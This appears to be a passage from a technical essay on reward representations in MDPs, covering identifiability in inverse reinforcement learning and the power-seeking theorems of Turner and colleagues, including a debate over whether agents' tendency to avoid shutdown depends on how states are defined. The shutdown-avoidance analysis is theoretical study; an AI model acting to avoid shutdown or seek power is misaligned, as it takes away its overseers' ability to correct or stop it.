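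Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward R(s,a,s') must be state-only if it gives the right policy under all transition probabilities. This is true of rewards R(s,a), because if the transition probabilities are the same for every action, a preference between actions can come only from the reward. It fails for rewards R(s,a,s') because adding γφ(s') − φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state, but the sum still gives the right policy under any transition probabilities, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves in the same setting.

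### Why the condition fails on triples

In the last-transition construction, the agent can only go from a copy of s to triples that begin with s. Two triples that share a predecessor therefore begin with the same state, and so do all the triples in a chain of links. A triple that begins with Left is never linked to one that begins with Right, so the condition fails whenever the original MDP has more than one state. The start states can't be linked to any other state either, because they have no predecessors.

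The ambiguity that Fu and colleagues wanted to remove also returns. On the triple (u, b, s), the shaping term γφ(s) − φ(u) is a state-only reward. In the Left/Right example with its usual reward of 1 for moving from Left to Right, let φ be 0 for Left and 1 for Right:

| State | Original reward | With the shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| (Left, stay, Left) | 0 | 0 |
| (Left, move, Right) | 1 | 1.9 |
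| (Right, stay, Right) | 0 | −0.1 |
| (Right, move, Left) | 0 | −1 |

The rewards in the two columns lead to the same behaviour, but they don't differ by a constant. An algorithm restricted to state-only rewards on triples cannot choose between them.

We can work out the whole ambiguity from the characterisation by Cao and colleagues. Two state-only rewards on triples explain the same behaviour of an expert with an entropy bonus if and only if they differ by

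$$\gamma\varphi(s) - \varphi(u) + z(u,b,s),$$

where φ is any function of the original states and z averages to zero over s for each u and b. (The rewards of the start states are arbitrary.) The first part is shaping. The second raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others without changing the average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S'-redistribution.

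The expert's behaviour also gives no information about transitions that can't happen. When we swap the controls, every action produces a triple that couldn't occur before, such as (Left, move, Left), so a reward learned on the old triples has no values for the new ones. A reward learned on the states Left and Right still applies because it depends only on where the agent is.

The intermediate-state construction with pre(s,a,s') also fails the condition, because each of those states leads to a single original state, so no two original states share a predecessor. The construction with reward labels can satisfy it. In the Left/Right example, copies of Left lead to (0, Left) and (1, Right), and copies of Right lead to (0, Left) and (0, Right), so all three labelled states are linked through shared predecessors. But this doesn't help in inverse reinforcement learning, because constructing the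 labels requires knowing which transitions earn the same reward.

### When the transition probabilities change

Suppose that an agent can try something or skip it. Trying pays +10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, and skipping pays 0. The chance of success is 0.7, so reward averaging stores

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4$$

as the reward for trying. If the chance of success later falls to 0.2, the true expected reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, but the stored figure is still 4. An agent that plans with it will go on trying, at an average loss of 6 each time, when it should stop as soon as the chance falls below one half.

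After the last-transition conversion, +10 and −10 are the rewards of two separate states. These rewards stay the same when the agent's chances of reaching the states change, so the agent gets −6 on average for trying and learns to skip. Reward labels and the states pre(s,a,s') also keep the rewards fixed. Using post(s,a) doesn't, because it averages the reward over next states before the chances change.

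The designer has to include every outcome that might become possible. If trying had always succeeded before, a list of supported triples would contain no state for failure, and so no reward for it.

All this assumes that the designer wrote down +10 and −10. A reward inferred from behaviour is less reliable, even if it has a separate value for each triple. Suppose that the run ends after one decision and the expert has an entropy bonus with weight 1. When the chance of success is 0.7, the expert tries with probability 0.982, because the average reward is 4. Any pair of rewards with that average produces exactly the same behaviour:

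| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average at 0.7 | Average at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 4 | −6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −53.6 | 138.4 | 4 | 100 |

An agent that learned the rewards in the last row would be eager to try as failure became more likely.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this in general. If S'-redistribution doesn't affect the training data, and the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. An agent with a separate reward for each outcome can adapt to new probabilities, but we can't infer those rewards from behaviour under a single set of probabilities.

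Behaviour in two environments can. If we also observe the expert when the chance of success is 0.2, we learn that the average there is −6. Writing x for the reward for success and y for the reward for failure, we then have

$$0.7x + 0.3y = 4, \qquad 0.2x + 0.8y = -6,$$

and the only solution is x = 10, y = −10. Recent work develops this idea. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even if they don't fully identify the reward.

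*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from the fact that two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities are enough. Because demonstrations are hard to collect, it gives algorithms for choosing the environments in which to ask the expert for demonstrations, with guarantees on how many are needed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this choice matters with an example of two environments, where a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

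*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results beyond finite state spaces and finds that, with only one environment, one can still identify rewards only up to shaping and changes in situations the expert never encounters. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes assumptions about the reward itself, using sparsity (the reward is zero almost everywhere) and low rank. Such assumptions help only if they are true. In the example above, a preference for sparse rewards might lead to 5.71 for success and 0 for failure. This gives the right average at 0.7, but the average is still positive at 0.2, so the agent would keep trying.

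### Theorems about power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study whether intelligent agents tend to gain power and avoid being shut down, whatever their goals. They define the power of a state roughly as the value an optimal agent could get starting there, averaged over many reward functions. Their theorems are about optimal policies in finite MDPs with state-only rewards.

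Turner and colleagues compare actions by how many reward functions favour each one. For any reward function, they consider all the ways of reassigning its values to the states. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that this holds when the action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the alternative's, provided that the environment meets certain symmetry conditions. For an agent that maximises its average reward, the relevant options are the states or cycles where it can remain forever. A shut-down agent has only one such option, so most rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

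Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved that advanced AI will seek power. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents usually can't observe the whole state, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of arbitrary ones.

To test the effect of expanding the state space, we can add two states, Start and Off, to the Left/Right example. From Start, one action leads to Off, where neither action does anything, and the other leads to Left, where the agent can stay or move as usual. The agent maximises its average reward. With state-only rewards, it should choose Off only if Off has a higher reward than both Left and Right. If the rewards are all different, this is true for one third of the ways to rearrange them among the states. In the other two thirds, the agent should stay on by going to Left.

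If we draw each reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the last-transition construction lowers the share of reward functions for which staying on is optimal from 67% to about 56%. Off now has two triples in which the agent can remain, (Off, stay, Off) and (Off, move, Off). The Left/Right part also has two such triples, plus the cycle of always moving. The theorem still applies, but the reward functions covered by its "most" now include ones that depend on which button the agent presses while it is off.

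Recording more of the past in the state weakens the tendency further. If the state includes every action so far and the run has a fixed length, each first action leads to the same number of possible histories. Half the rearrangements then favour Off, so the tendency disappears. This is expected, because a reward that depends on actions can make any deterministic policy optimal by assigning 1 to that policy's action in each state and 0 to all others.

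### Who decides what counts as a state

A commenter called Ofer raised this as an objection to the theorems. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog in the state, every state has the same power (at least when rewards are independent and identically distributed across states). The result therefore seems to depend on an arbitrary choice by whoever writes down the MDP.

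Turner replied in a post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which is also on Turner's own site as *MDPs are not subjective*. Turner argues that the choice of MDP isn't arbitrary, because a real agent receives observations and sends actions in a particular format, and that format and the workings of the environment together determine the MDP. For example, the "game over" screen in the video game Pac-Man is not a vast number of different states, because the agent doesn't receive it as a vast number of different inputs. If it did, most rewards would favour dying.

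Another commenter answers that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Turner agrees that more than one design is possible. To make a prediction, one should consider the designs that people might use, decide which rewards are likely for each, and apply the theorems. Turner finds it plausible that the choice of design makes little difference in practice, but doesn't claim it.

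Ofer then argued more generally that one can add a log of all past actions to any MDP without changing anything else, and that it would be strange if this log could remove the incentive to seek power. Turner concedes that the incentive disappears for most rewards on the enlarged state space. But rewards chosen for the original states don't depend on the log, so they produce the same behaviour as before, including any tendency to avoid shutdown. Turner thinks the rewards that people want to give an agent have this kind of structure and are not random functions of its action history.

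The same distinction applies to the last-transition construction. If we carry the original MDP's state-only rewards over to the triples, each reward still depends only on the current state, and 67% still favour staying on in the example above. The figure is 56% if we also allow rewards that depend on the previous state and action. Turner argues that the representation determines which rewards a designer can express, and that the theory should reflect this.

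Ofer and Turner didn't reach agreement. Ofer pointed out that a complex environment may already contain a log. For example, if the environment is deterministic and reversible, one can usually work out past actions from the current state. Turner replied that an ordinary record, such as a security camera's, differs from the imagined log because a destroyed agent can no longer affect what the camera records.
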